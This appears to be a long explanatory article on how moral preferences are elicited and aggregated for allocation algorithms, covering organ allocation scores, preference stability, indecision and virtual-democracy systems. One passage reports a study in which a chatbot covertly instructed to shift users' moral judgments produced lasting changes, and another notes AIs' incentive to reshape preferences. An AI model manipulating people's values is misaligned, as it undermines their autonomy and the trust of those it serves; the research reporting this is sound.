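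OPTN also had a research firm estimate the weights implied by past lung allocations. Nearness had a weight of 81 percent, compared with 10 percent in the exercise. But the 81 percent came from comparing a patient at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away, which may be too far for a transplant. Over more realistic distances, the weight was far smaller, though still larger than that of any other factor. A weight derived from survey answers or past decisions means little unless people know which extremes it compares.

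The economist Alvin Roth, who helped design kidney exchange, worried about using the method at all. In *Deceased organ allocation in the U.S., moving towards a more continuous system* (2021), he called it orderly but said it could not integrate the different aspects people were evaluating. A participant can say that urgency matters three times as much as distance without any idea how many patients would die on the waiting list under those weights.

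### What is in force

OPTN introduced the new lung score in 2023. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN, lists the score's original weights and those of a later revision in its *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*.

| Criterion | 2020 exercise, groups counted equally | Score from 2023 | Revised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 18% | 25% | 23.6% |
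| Survival after the transplant | 19% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Being under 18 | 22% | 20% | 18.9% |
| Being biologically hard to match | 18% | 15% | 14.2% |
| Having once donated an organ | 11% | 5% | 4.7% |
| Nearness and ease of transport | 10% | 10% | 15% |

The 2023 score kept nearness at the 10 percent that participants had given it, but put more weight on urgency and survival. In October 2025, HRSA reported that more lungs were going to patients who were not next on the list, a rise that coincided with the new score. The following month, OPTN's board voted to raise the weight of nearness to 15 percent and reduce the others in proportion. The board used an emergency procedure, without the usual public consultation beforehand. The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group that opposes the change, says it took effect in May 2026. HRSA's *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS)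 Now in Effect* confirms that the revised weights now apply.

Moving five points of weight to nearness can change who gets a lung. In an invented example, a distant patient has 60 points from the other criteria under the 2023 weights, and a nearby patient has 53. The distant patient gets a tenth of the points available for nearness, and the nearby patient gets seven tenths. The 2023 weights allow 10 points for nearness, so the distant patient ranks first by 61 to 60. The revised weights allow 15 and scale down the other criteria, so the nearby patient ranks first by about 60.6 to 58.2.

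OPTN's lung committee unanimously opposed the change. According to the Lung Transplant Foundation, the committee's members feared that more people in urgent need would die while waiting. In a public comment to HRSA, Neeraj Sinha objected that the change also reduced the points for patients with blood type O, which OPTN had raised in September 2023 after their transplant rate fell. HRSA expects the change to shorten journeys, simplify logistics and improve compliance, but accepts that it will not completely stop lungs from going to patients out of turn.

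Participants ranked nearness last as a reason to favour one patient over another, which counts against the change. But the exercise can't settle this dispute, because nobody asked them what to do if the people allocating lungs began to skip patients on the list.

For kidneys, the weights have had less effect. *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys* (Larkin, 2022) describes an exercise in which 431 participants compared short descriptions of patients rather than abstract criteria. They gave the highest priority to patients who could no longer get dialysis and the lowest to those who lived near the donor's hospital. One participant wanted to know whether the patient's own behaviour had contributed to the urgency. The drinking habits in Freedman and colleagues' survey may have raised the same concern.

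Hospital staff made up 65 percent of the participants, patients 10 percent, and the general public and others 1 percent, or about four people. When OPTN gave the six groups equal weight, each of those four had roughly 65 times as much influence as a member of hospital staff. The result is hard to defend as the view of the public whether groups or individuals are counted equally, and OPTN said the exercise was not an opinion survey.

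Larkin and White (2022), in *Update on Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata*, explain that the results were meant to guide the committees' choice of weights, not dictate it. The committees planned to test different weights in simulations before choosing any. *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* describes a program that cut the time needed to simulate a year of kidney allocation from more than six hours to about 15 seconds. Its developers simulated 50,000 policies and built a website where committee members could compare the results. This partly answers Roth's objection, because people could judge the effects of a set of weights instead of rating criteria in isolation.

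This work had not produced a kidney score by early 2026. HRSA's *Modernization in Action* (2025) announced a pause in all new work on continuous distribution while OPTN dealt with organs going to patients out of turn. HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) confirmed in January that the pause would last until OPTN fixed the problem. By then, a working group had drafted a faster procedure for hard-to-place kidneys, and OPTN was still allocating kidneys by category.

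## Asking the same people again: how stable moral preferences are

Freedman and colleagues asked each of their 289 participants about each pair of patients once. If someone gave the kidney to a young heavy drinker over an old light drinker, the researchers counted that as the person's preference and didn't check whether they would say the same a few days later. Most studies of this kind assume that people have fixed preferences and that one round of questions reveals them.

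There was already some reason to doubt that moral preferences are stable. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people six dilemmas like the trolley problem twice, about a week apart, and changed only the characters' names. Depending on the dilemma, between 8 and 20 percent of people switched sides on whether to sacrifice one person to save five.

Boerstler and colleagues found something similar with kidney patients. Their participants compared 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features in a new order. The researchers analysed data from 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second. When nearly everybody agreed about a pair, individuals hardly ever changed their answers. On more divisive pairs, they differed from their own usual answer about 10 to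 18 percent of the time. Only 5 of the 52 people in the second study gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

These changes don't look like slips. Participants in the second study had to confirm every choice, and they changed it less than 2 percent of the time. They also took longer on average when their answer differed from their usual one.

### A larger study

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with enough people to compare different kinds of participant. They ran five sessions about two days apart. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions, and 132 completed all five. The analysis covers only the 404, who may have been more careful than the people who dropped out.

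Each session again had 60 comparisons. Eight features described each patient: dependents, years of life gained, years on the waiting list, weekly work hours after the transplant, daily drinks before diagnosis, past violent crimes, obesity, and the chance of rejecting the kidney. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session. One patient was better on seven of the eight features in the two easiest pairs, while each patient was better on four in the two hardest.

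In one of the hardest pairs, patient A had waited nine years and had no criminal record. Patient B had waited seven years and had committed two serious crimes, but had four dependents to A's two and would gain 15 years of life to A's 10.

### Measuring two kinds of instability

Response stability is the share of occasions on which a person gave their more frequent answer to a repeated pair:

$$\text{response stability} = \frac{\text{times the person chose their more frequent patient}}{\text{times the person saw the pair}}$$

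Someone who sees a pair ten times and chooses A eight times is 80 percent stable. The other 20 percent is their response instability.

Unstable answers don't prove that a preference has changed. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person whose weights never change will still choose each of two nearly equal patients about half the time. Keswani and colleagues therefore also measured model stability. They fitted a separate statistical model to each session's choices, had the models predict choices for 10,000 random pairs, and checked how often two sessions' models agreed beyond what chance would produce:

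$$\text{model stability} = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Suppose one person's Monday and Friday models agree on 80 percent of pairs. If both models pick the left-hand patient half the time, they would agree on 50 percent by chance, so model stability is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6, where 1 would mean identical predictions.

Even a perfectly consistent person would usually score below 1, because 60 choices aren't enough to determine a model exactly. Boerstler and colleagues checked this with simulated participants who followed a fixed list of rules. Models from different sessions of the same simulated participant agreed on about 88 percent of pairs, compared with about 80 percent for real participants. Models of two different people agreed on about 74 percent. Real people therefore seem to agree with themselves only slightly more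 than with strangers. But this comparison slightly understates the difference, because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions and so contained less random error.

### How much people changed

On average, participants in the larger study departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair, and more often on harder pairs. Someone who tossed a coin every time would have done so 34 to 38 percent of the time, rather than 50, because one patient usually gets chosen more often by luck. So people were far from choosing at random, even on hard pairs.

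Still, 20 percent is a lot. Someone who departs from their usual answer at random that often will give the same answer on two occasions only 68 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) also found a 68 percent match when ten people compared the same chatbot answers twice, three days apart.

People's responses were also less stable if they considered many features or took longer to answer. Keswani and colleagues see these links, and the link to difficulty, as signs that the instability is more than random noise. The link to difficulty is weak evidence for that, because random error also changes close calls more often than clear ones.

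The models from two sessions agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were. The correlation was only −0.12, so time explains very little of the variation in agreement, at least over two weeks.

Keswani and colleagues then divided participants at the median on both measures, which gave four groups.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Models across sessions | People | How they decided |
|---|---|---|---|
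| Stable | Stable | 147 | Used few features and relied more and more on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Also came to rely more on one feature, but started with a more complex approach |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout, with little change in their importance |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most features and changed their relative importance a great deal |

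The table shows three patterns of change. People with stable answers simplified their decisions as they went along. The 55 people in the third group kept weighing many things in much the same way, and their answers wavered. People in the last group kept changing what mattered most to them. They also answered faster than the third group, which may mean they thought less carefully. The size of this group doesn't show how common serious instability is, because a split at the median always labels about half of the people unstable.

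### What this does to a machine that learns from people

Keswani and colleagues trained models to predict each participant's choices. Models trained on one person's answers alone had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. They also fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on half of everyone's choices combined. This pooled model narrowed the gap to 5 points but made more errors than the individual models in every group.

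Some of this error is unavoidable. If a person gives their usual answer 80 percent of the time and otherwise departs from it at random, a model that always predicts the usual answer will still be wrong 20 percent of the time, even though it matches the person's settled view. Giving a pooled model information about how consistent each person is doesn't help much. When Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, accuracy changed by less than a percentage point, rising with some methods and falling with others.

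For the least stable group, prediction errors rose with the number of comparisons since training in three of the four tests, and the rise in the fourth fell just short of statistical significance. Constant random error can't explain this, because if someone wavers around a fixed view, a model trained on their first session should do as well on the fifth session as on the second. Either these people's priorities had changed or they were applying them less carefully.

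Random instability matters less for a program that serves a whole population. Suppose 60 percent of people really prefer patient B, and everyone chooses against their real preference 14 percent of the time. B then gets 0.6 × 0.86 + 0.4 × 0.14, or about 57 percent of the choices. The majority is smaller, but a program like Freedman and colleagues', which needs little more than the right order to break ties, would still favour B. This holds only if the errors are random. If most people simplify their decisions as they go along, a one-session survey and a five-session survey could produce different priorities, however many people took part.

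### Which answer should count?

Suppose a participant sees the hard pair described earlier. In her first two sessions she chooses patient A, who has no criminal record. In her last two she chooses patient B, who has more dependents. A machine meant to follow her preferences could use the earlier answer, the later one, an average, or none of these.

A participant who changes her answer may be tired. After a couple of hundred comparisons, she may look only at the number of dependents. In that case, her earlier answer is a better guide to her preferences, because she gave it after considering everything.

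Or judging so many patients may have shown her that dependents matter most to her, since people often work out what they want while choosing. In that case, the later answer is the better one.

A third possibility is that her values have changed. She used to think that people who had committed serious crimes deserved less priority, and she no longer does. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes this kind of change from learning, because the new preference is no better informed than the old one. Respect for her is a reason to follow her current view. But patient A, who would have received the kidney a week earlier, could reasonably ask why a change in her values, without any new information, should decide who gets it.

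Averaging her answers makes sense if she wavered at random, because the errors tend to cancel out, but it makes less sense if her view changed. If a dependent was worth two years of life to her in the first week and ten in the second, the average of six describes a view she never held. A forced choice doesn't let her say she is torn or indifferent. If she is, using neither answer might be right, although the outcome still matters to the patients.

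Under each of these explanations, she would pick A and then B, and by the end her choices might depend on fewer features. Keswani and colleagues note that either fatigue or learning could have caused the simplification they observed. One result slightly favors fatigue. People with stable answers used few features, yet at the end of the study they still tended to rate more of them as important. If they had decided that only one or two features mattered, they would probably have said so. But the differences between the groups were small, and people often misjudge what drives their own decisions.

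The problem isn't limited to kidneys. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that any behaviour is compatible with any set of preferences, given the right assumptions about the person's mistakes. Someone who picks B may want B and choose well, or want A and consistently fail to choose it. Looking for the simplest explanation doesn't solve this, because some absurd explanations are just as simple as the sensible one. Somebody has to decide what counts as a mistake, because observation alone can't settle it.

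Asking again can still rule out some explanations. If the participant returns to A in her next session, she probably hadn't reached a considered new view. For this reason, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 people back for a third round. Those who had switched sides on a dilemma between the first two rounds were more likely than others to switch again. Only 16 percent of participants said they had changed their mind about a dilemma after thinking or talking about it, and they accounted for fewer than a fifth of the switches. Most switches therefore don't look like the result of reasoning.

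However, a lasting change in someone's moral judgments may not deserve respect. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people discussed examples of bad behaviour with a chatbot secretly instructed to make their judgments stricter or more lenient. Their judgments moved in the intended direction and were still different two weeks later. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than one that stuck to neutral topics. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway, but Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled out drift as the explanation. Someone who saw only the ratings could easily mistake the result for a considered change of mind.

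No simple rule about timing avoids these problems. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight rules for deciding which of a person's preferences an AI should serve, and finds faults in all of them. Serving people's initial preferences can lock them into views they would have outgrown, while serving their final preferences gives the AI an incentive to make those preferences easier to satisfy. The most cautious rule allows only actions that every version of the person would consider at least as good as doing nothing, which often leaves doing nothing as the only option. That would be a poor rule for allocating kidneys, because doing nothing leaves both patients without one.

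Researchers could instead leave out people who contradict themselves, but this can change the result. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined ratings of how harmful requests to a chatbot were. Inconsistent raters tended to consider the requests less harmful, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues would rather discard or downweight answers with no real opinion behind them, as when one person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100, and keep genuine preferences that are still forming. In the kidney study, the people whose answers were least stable also considered the most features, so excluding them would give more influence to people who decide by one or two.

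## What forced choices leave out: reasons, rules of thumb and indecision

Nina, an invented respondent, has to choose which of two kidney patients gets a transplant. Patient A has two children and would gain 10 years of life. Patient B has one child and would gain 14. They are otherwise the same. Nina chooses B, and the survey records only that choice.

She may have picked B because she cares more about years of life than about children. She may think that one child losing a parent is as bad as two children losing one, which leaves only the years of life to decide between the patients. She may have been torn and picked B because she had to pick somebody. Or she may not mind who gets this kidney, as long as patients without children get a fair share of kidneys overall. These reasons call for different programs, but they all lead to the same answer here. Asking her again next week would show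 whether her answer is stable, but not why she gave it.

### Twenty people explain their choices

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans online about decisions like Nina's. Participants imagined being community members of a hospital committee writing rules for kidney allocation. They said which features of a patient should count, explained their choices in three pairs of patients, and discussed whether AI could help. The researchers built the first pair from features that the participant considered relevant. The second and third pairs were the same for everyone and came from Boerstler and colleagues' study, where many people had changed their answers. Participants split 14 to 6 and 12 to 8 on these two pairs.

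Ten of the 20 people interviewed used at least one feature in a way that a single weight can't describe. One considered whether a patient had children but not how many, because the suffering seemed "enormous in both situations", whether one child or two might lose a parent. Others ignored small differences, such as two extra years on the waiting list. Some counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live 5 to 10 years on average.

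Participants also had different reasons for using the same feature. Some cared about drinking because a heavy drinker might not look after the new kidney, and others because they held patients responsible for their past behaviour. Both groups would choose the light drinker in a survey like Freedman and colleagues', but they might well disagree about a patient who used to drink heavily and has stopped for good.

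When a pair was difficult, some participants decided by the feature that mattered most to them. Others gave each patient points. One counted three points for A and two for B, then said that children and years of life should weigh more. Another put more weight on waiting time when the patients were otherwise similar. Many said that assigning weights to features and adding them up best described how they decided, but they could say only which weights were larger, not what the weights were.

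Four participants changed their minds about a feature while discussing it. One said that a patient's working hours shouldn't matter, then used them as a sign of how good the patient's life would be after the transplant. Six were unsure of some of their judgments. One gave the kidney to a patient with a dependent rather than to one who would gain more years, and added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

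Thirteen participants thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, but 17 wanted it used cautiously and with a lot of human oversight. One objected that AIs "don't think like me" and might rank priorities differently. Another was most afraid of an AI without empathy, which would no longer see that a person's life has value. Others considered a lack of feeling an advantage. Some suspected that they favoured parents because they were parents themselves, and hoped an AI would be more objective.

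Twenty interviews can't show how common each way of deciding is, and people sometimes invent reasons for a choice afterwards. One way to test their explanations is to build rules of thumb into a model and see whether it predicts choices better.

### Simplify first, then compare

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built a model that works in two steps:

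1. It simplifies each feature by a rule of thumb, such as counting any number of children as "some".
2. It adds up the simplified values for each patient and compares the totals.

In its basic form, the chance of choosing A is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma\left(\sum_i \big[h_i(a_i) - h_i(b_i)\big]\right)$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two patients' values for feature $i$, $h_i$ is the rule of thumb for that feature, and $\sigma$ turns the difference into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry model. A weighted sum is the special case in which every rule just multiplies the feature by a weight. The program learns the rules from each person's choices. In a more flexible version, the rule for one feature can depend on another, so that years of life might count only for patients without children.

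Suppose Nina values a patient's having children at 0.6, however many they have, and each year of life at 0.05. Patients in her survey have no children, one or two, so the true values for children are 0, 0.6 and 0.6. A weighted sum has to add the same amount for every child, and the straight line that best fits those three values rises by 0.3 per child.

| Model | Patient A (2 children, 10 years) | Patient B (1 child, 14 years) | Prediction |
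|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 | 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.0 | A, with a 52% chance |
| Simplify, then compare | 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 | 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3 | B, with a 55% chance |

The weighted sum favours the wrong patient because it gives A credit for a second child, which Nina ignores. It also values the first child at 6 years of life, when Nina thinks it is worth 12.

Cousins and colleagues tested their model on 55 of Boerstler and colleagues' participants, training it on 70 percent of each person's choices and predicting the rest. The model was right 90 percent of the time in both studies, compared with 90 percent for a weighted sum in the first and 89 percent in the second. The gap was wider for five simulated people who followed rules of thumb, with the new model right 89 percent of the time and the weighted sum 85 percent.

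Real people may still use rules of thumb, even though the new model is hardly better at predicting their choices. In Nina's example the two models disagree about a close call, and people's answers vary most on close calls. Most features in the data also had only three possible values, which a straight line can often fit fairly well.

The stronger argument for the model is that people may be able to check it. For one participant, it showed that going from no dependents to one mattered much more than going from one to two, and that extra years of life mattered only if the patient had no dependents. A weighted sum showed neither pattern and was slightly less accurate, at 76 percent compared with the model's 78 percent. A hospital could show the participant these rules and ask whether they are right, but Cousins and colleagues say researchers still need to test whether users understand and trust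 such models. The model did recover the rules of simulated people, such as one who gave a point to anyone who had waited more than six years, but a model can predict a real person's choices without matching how that person thinks.

### When people can decline to choose

A better model of Nina's reasons doesn't help if she had no preference and picked B only because the survey required an answer. In *Indecision Modeling* (2020), McElfresh, Chan and colleagues gave about 120 people the same 15 questions about who should get a kidney. Half of them had to choose a patient, while the others could also choose to flip a coin. Those who could choose the coin flip did so in 275 of their 930 answers, about 30 percent.

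On one question, people who had to choose a patient favoured the same one by 54 to 6. In the group that could also choose to flip a coin, 35 did so, while 22 chose that patient and 5 chose the other. A program trained on the forced answers would treat the question as a near-consensus and miss that most people preferred a coin toss when it was available. Bigman and Gray found something similar about self-driving cars when they let people say that a car should treat men and women equally.

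Researchers can't easily convert coin flips into ordinary votes. When people had to choose, the less popular patient in each pair got 16.6 percent of the votes on average. In the group that could flip a coin, that patient's share was 11.3 percent if the flips were excluded and 22.7 percent if each flip counted as half a vote for each patient. Both differences from the forced-choice result were statistically significant.

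In a larger experiment, McElfresh and colleagues compared five explanations of why people flip a coin. They fitted a model of each explanation to half of each person's 40 answers and tested it on the other half. The table covers the 106 people who chose the coin at least once.

| A person flips a coin when... | People whose answers this predicted best |
|---|---|
| the two patients have about equally strong claims | 29 |
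| both patients have strong claims | 22 |
| one patient has a much stronger claim than the other | 11 |
| neither patient has a strong claim | 8 |
| neither patient is clearly better on every feature | 0 |

A neural network, which gives no explanation, was the best predictor for another 30 people, and simpler models did best for the remaining 6. Some people, but not all, seem to be undecided only when the options are nearly equal, although researchers often assume this is true of everyone. The individual counts are less reliable, because 20 answers is little data for fitting a model and several models often did almost equally well.

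Nina might flip a coin because she firmly believes that a lottery is the fairest way to choose between two people who both need a kidney, not because she is undecided. Researchers have since given language models the option of a coin flip too (*Who Gets the Kidney?*, 2025).

### Torn or indifferent

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, distinguish two kinds of indecision. In their model, a person has several priorities, each with its own weight, and doesn't always combine them into one verdict. The model therefore adds up the evidence for each patient separately. The person is indifferent if there is little evidence for either patient, and in conflict if there is a lot for both and it nearly balances.

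In the invented numbers below, Nina is indifferent if the total evidence is less than 0.25. She is torn if the total is higher but the difference is less than a quarter of the total.

| Pair | Evidence for A | Evidence for B | Total | Difference | Nina |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A has two children, B would gain 20 more years | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.02 | is torn |
| A had three drinks a week, B had four | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | is indifferent |
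| A has two children, B would gain 2 more years | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.36 | prefers A |

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the two options' scores, so it predicts the same nearly even split for the first two pairs. But Nina might want a program to treat them differently. She wouldn't mind if other people's preferences settled the choice between the two drinkers. For the first pair, she might want more information about the patients, or prefer that a doctor decide. Flanigan and Si suggest that indifference shows where a group can easily compromise and that conflict shows where a decision is morally difficult.

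They also searched the transcripts of Keswani and colleagues' 20 interviews for signs of indecision and found at least one sign in 18 of them. But these signs included hedging and self-correction, which are common in ordinary speech, so the count probably overstates how many people were undecided.

### Learning from "I can't decide"

Flanigan and Si used simulations to find out how much indecision matters when a program learns someone's priorities. They created 40 artificial people, each with random weights on five features, and had the program choose the most informative questions to ask them.

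In one set of simulations, the artificial people had to pick a side even when they were undecided. Some chose at random, some went by their most important priority, and some favoured whichever patient was more like themselves. The program then chose patients according to the weights it had learned. On average its choices lost little value, at most 2.6 percent of the difference between the best and worst patient available, but the worst single mistakes reached 39 percent of the greatest possible loss when people favoured patients like themselves, and 21 percent when they chose at random.

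In another set, the artificial people could report that they were undecided, and the program learned much faster. Flanigan and Si measured its error on a scale from 0 to 2 by adding up the differences between the true and learned weights. With a moderate amount of indecision, the error fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions and to 0.014 after 100. With forced choices, it was 0.16 after 100 questions, even though these artificial people settled their indecision exactly as the program assumed. Throwing away the undecided answers was worse, with an error of 0.34.

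Choosing "A" shows only which side is stronger, while "I can't decide" shows that neither side is much stronger than the other. If Nina can't choose between two children and 20 years of life, the program learns from that one answer roughly how she trades one for the other. Learning was almost equally fast whether people said they were torn or indifferent, or only that they were undecided. Whether someone is torn or indifferent may still matter for what a program should do next.

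These tests used only artificial people, who reported their indecision accurately apart from some random error. Real people might say "I can't decide" to save effort. Flanigan and Si also warn that the benefit could be smaller in an ordinary survey, where the program doesn't choose the questions. When indecision was very common, forced choices worked better.

### Wishes about the whole rule

Each priority in the simulations concerned one feature of a patient, such as age. Flanigan and Si's full model also covers priorities about how a program behaves across all its cases. Suppose Nina wants half of the kidneys to go to patients without children. If the program has four kidneys and must choose between a parent and a patient without children for each one, she wants two of the four to go to parents.

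A survey now asks her who should get the first kidney. The answer that fits her wish depends on how the program allocates the other three, which it can do in eight ways.

| Other three kidneys that go to parents | Ways this can happen | Distance from an even split if the parent gets the first kidney | Distance if the other patient gets it | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Parent |
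| 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Parent |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Patient without children |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Patient without children |

The parent is the better choice in four of the eight ways and the patient without children in the other four, always by the same margin. So if Nina has no idea what will happen to the other kidneys, her wish gives her no reason to choose one patient over the other.

Suppose she also slightly prefers parents. That preference then decides each question, so she chooses the parent all four times. A program that learned from her answers would give all four kidneys to parents, which is as far as possible from what she mainly wanted. It would also predict her answers perfectly, so the researchers would have no warning of the problem. Flanigan and Si give a similar example in which a person cares mostly about equality and slightly about family, and the program learns to favour the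 family every time.

They proved that if a wish cancels out like this in every comparison, no number of such comparisons can reveal how much it matters to the person, even if the researchers know the person may have it. A better statistical method therefore wouldn't help.

The proof assumes that people give equal consideration to every possible way of deciding the other cases, but real people may not. If Nina expects hospitals to favour parents, she might choose patients without children to make up for it. Or she might alternate between the two groups, which researchers could mistake for inconsistency. In either case, her wish would affect her answers, and a program that treated each answer as a separate judgment would misread them.

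A wish that doesn't cancel out completely can also lead a program to the wrong result. In another of Flanigan and Si's examples, a person wants one of two recipients to get slightly more than half of the goods. Each comparison favors that recipient, so the program gives them everything.

Other common ideas of fairness also concern the whole rule. One is that nobody should get too little in the long run. Another is that two cases that differ only in a patient's race should have the same outcome, which we can check only by comparing them. Similarly, Freedman and colleagues' priorities affected patients with different blood types unevenly, but this was visible only across many cases.

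### Asking for the priorities themselves

Flanigan and Si propose asking people directly how they want a rule to behave. Researchers have also tried this method for chatbots. Nina would describe her priorities in her own words, and the program would turn each one into a formula. It would then ask her to compare patients and explain her choices. If an explanation revealed a new priority, the program would add it to the others and reinterpret her earlier answers.

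The translation into formulas is the hardest part. When Nina says that patients without children should get a fair share, she might mean half of the kidneys, a share that matches their numbers on the waiting list, or just enough that they aren't shut out. If 30 percent of the people on the list have no children, the first formula gives them 50 of every 100 kidneys and the second gives them 30. Nina may not have decided which she means. Flanigan and Si suggest that the program store several versions and ask her about them when the difference would affect its decisions.

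Their proposal also requires asking Nina to compare whole rules, for example one that saves more years of life in total and another that gives more kidneys to patients without children. Knowing that she cares about a fair share doesn't reveal how much she cares, and their proof shows that comparing single patients may never reveal it. The website that showed OPTN's committee members the simulated results of different policies allowed such comparisons, though it wasn't built to measure anyone's priorities.

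Flanigan and Si haven't yet tried the method on people. It might work, since interview participants readily named values such as urgency and fairness. But several changed their minds while explaining themselves, so a program that asks Nina for her priorities may change them.

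## Food donations: letting models of stakeholders vote

Even a perfect model of Nina's priorities would represent only Nina. Freedman and colleagues dealt with disagreement by pooling everyone's answers into one set of scores. Another method, virtual democracy, uses each person's answers to build a separate model of their preferences. When a new case comes up, each model predicts how that person would rank the options, and a voting rule combines the rankings into a decision. People answer questions once and in effect vote on every later case, which is useful to an organisation that makes a hundred decisions a day and can't hold a ballot for each one.

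### Averaging 1.3 million models

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built such a system from the Moral Machine's dilemmas about self-driving cars. They had 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 visitors, or about 14 each. The system has four steps:

1. Collect people's choices between pairs of outcomes.
2. Fit a separate model to each person's choices. It gives a weight to each of 23 features, such as the number of girls or whether the victims are passengers.
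3. Average all the sets of weights into one.
4. In a new dilemma, score every option with the average weights and pick the highest.

The car never holds a vote, because the third step has already averaged the models into one. It would have only a split second to decide, too little time to consult a million models. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that once there is a single averaged model, the choice of voting rule hardly matters. The highest-scoring option is a winner under any rule that treats all options alike and never penalises an option for moving up in somebody's ranking. The earlier decision to average the models therefore matters more than the choice of rule.

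To test the averaging, they compared its choices in 3,000 dilemmas with the results of a vote among the individual models, estimated by sampling. The two agreed 98.2 percent of the time with two options and 95.1 percent with ten. These figures measure how closely the average matches a vote among the models, not how well the models predict people. Many of the dilemmas may also have been easy, since *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) reports that random Moral Machine dilemmas usually produce very similar preferences across countries.

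The individual models are probably the weaker part. In a simulation with 20 artificial voters and 10 features, a vote among the learned models picked the right winner 84.3 percent of the time after 30 comparisons per voter, and 92.4 percent after 100. The real visitors made only about 14 comparisons each, and their models had 23 features. Noothigattu and colleagues expected much of the error to cancel out across so many people.

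They still called the system a proof of concept. Visitors might have been poorly informed or answered too quickly. The features included gender and profession, which many people think a car should ignore, but left out the probability and severity of harm. The system was also meant only for cases where there was no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law didn't determine what the car should do.

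### Who gets the food

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, tried virtual democracy with far fewer people, who knew the decisions well. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity. When a shop or other donor has surplus food, the charity chooses a food pantry, shelter or similar organisation to receive it, and a volunteer drives it there. Employees called dispatchers made these choices by hand, and on a busy day each handled more than 100 donations. They often chose what was convenient, and 20 percent of the organisations received 70 percent of the donations.

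Donors tend to be in wealthier areas. Sending food to the nearest organisation keeps drives short but can leave poorer areas with less. Sending it where the need is greatest can mean longer drives, which make volunteers harder to find.

Over a year, the researchers built 23 models with people from four groups: the charity's staff, recipient organisations, volunteers and donors. The people who eat the food did not take part, because the charity had no contact details for them and, Lee and colleagues argued, they seldom know how the food reaches them. Employees of the recipient organisations represented their interests instead. Leaving out the people who eat the food is a serious gap, since they have the most to lose from a bad allocation. Recruiting volunteers by email also produced a group in which all but one person was white.

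Eight features, drawn mainly from earlier interviews with stakeholders, described each possible match:

- the travel time
- the number of people the organisation serves
- access to fresh food in the area
- the area's median income
- its poverty rate
- the time since the organisation's last donation
- the number of donations it had received in the past three months
- whether the food was a common type, such as bread, or a less common one, such as meat

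Lee and colleagues left out addresses and types of organisation because these might reveal the recipients' race, age or gender and trigger prejudice. Flanigan and Si include WeBuildAI among the systems built on comparisons of single cases, which can miss what people want from a rule as a whole. But the two features about past donations partly solve this problem, because a participant who wants the food spread widely can favour organisations that haven't received donations recently.

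### Two models of the same person

Each participant first spent an hour choosing between organisations in 40 to 50 pairs while thinking aloud. A program learned weights from these choices. In a second session, participants wrote their own rule by giving points for each feature, and adjusted it after trying it on a few pairs. Thirteen of them then answered another 50 to 100 questions to retrain the learned model.

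The researchers then asked each participant which of the two models represented them better, a check that most studies of this kind leave out. Before the participant chose, the researchers drew both models as graphs labelled only X and Y, and went through the cases where the models' decisions differed from each other or from the participant's. Of the 15 people who got this far, ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rule.

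Lee and colleagues report results on 50 new comparisons for 14 of these people. On average, the learned models predicted 83 percent of the choices and the handwritten rules predicted 78 percent. The learned models ranged from 56 to 94 percent, so at least one was little better than chance. The learned models had an advantage, because many participants had trained them last, after their own views had developed.

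The director of a shelter and food pantry chose his own rule, which predicted 76 percent of his choices, over a learned model that predicted 90 percent. He thought policy should start from principles and didn't trust his case-by-case answers. One volunteer had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, then decided while writing a rule that size shouldn't matter.

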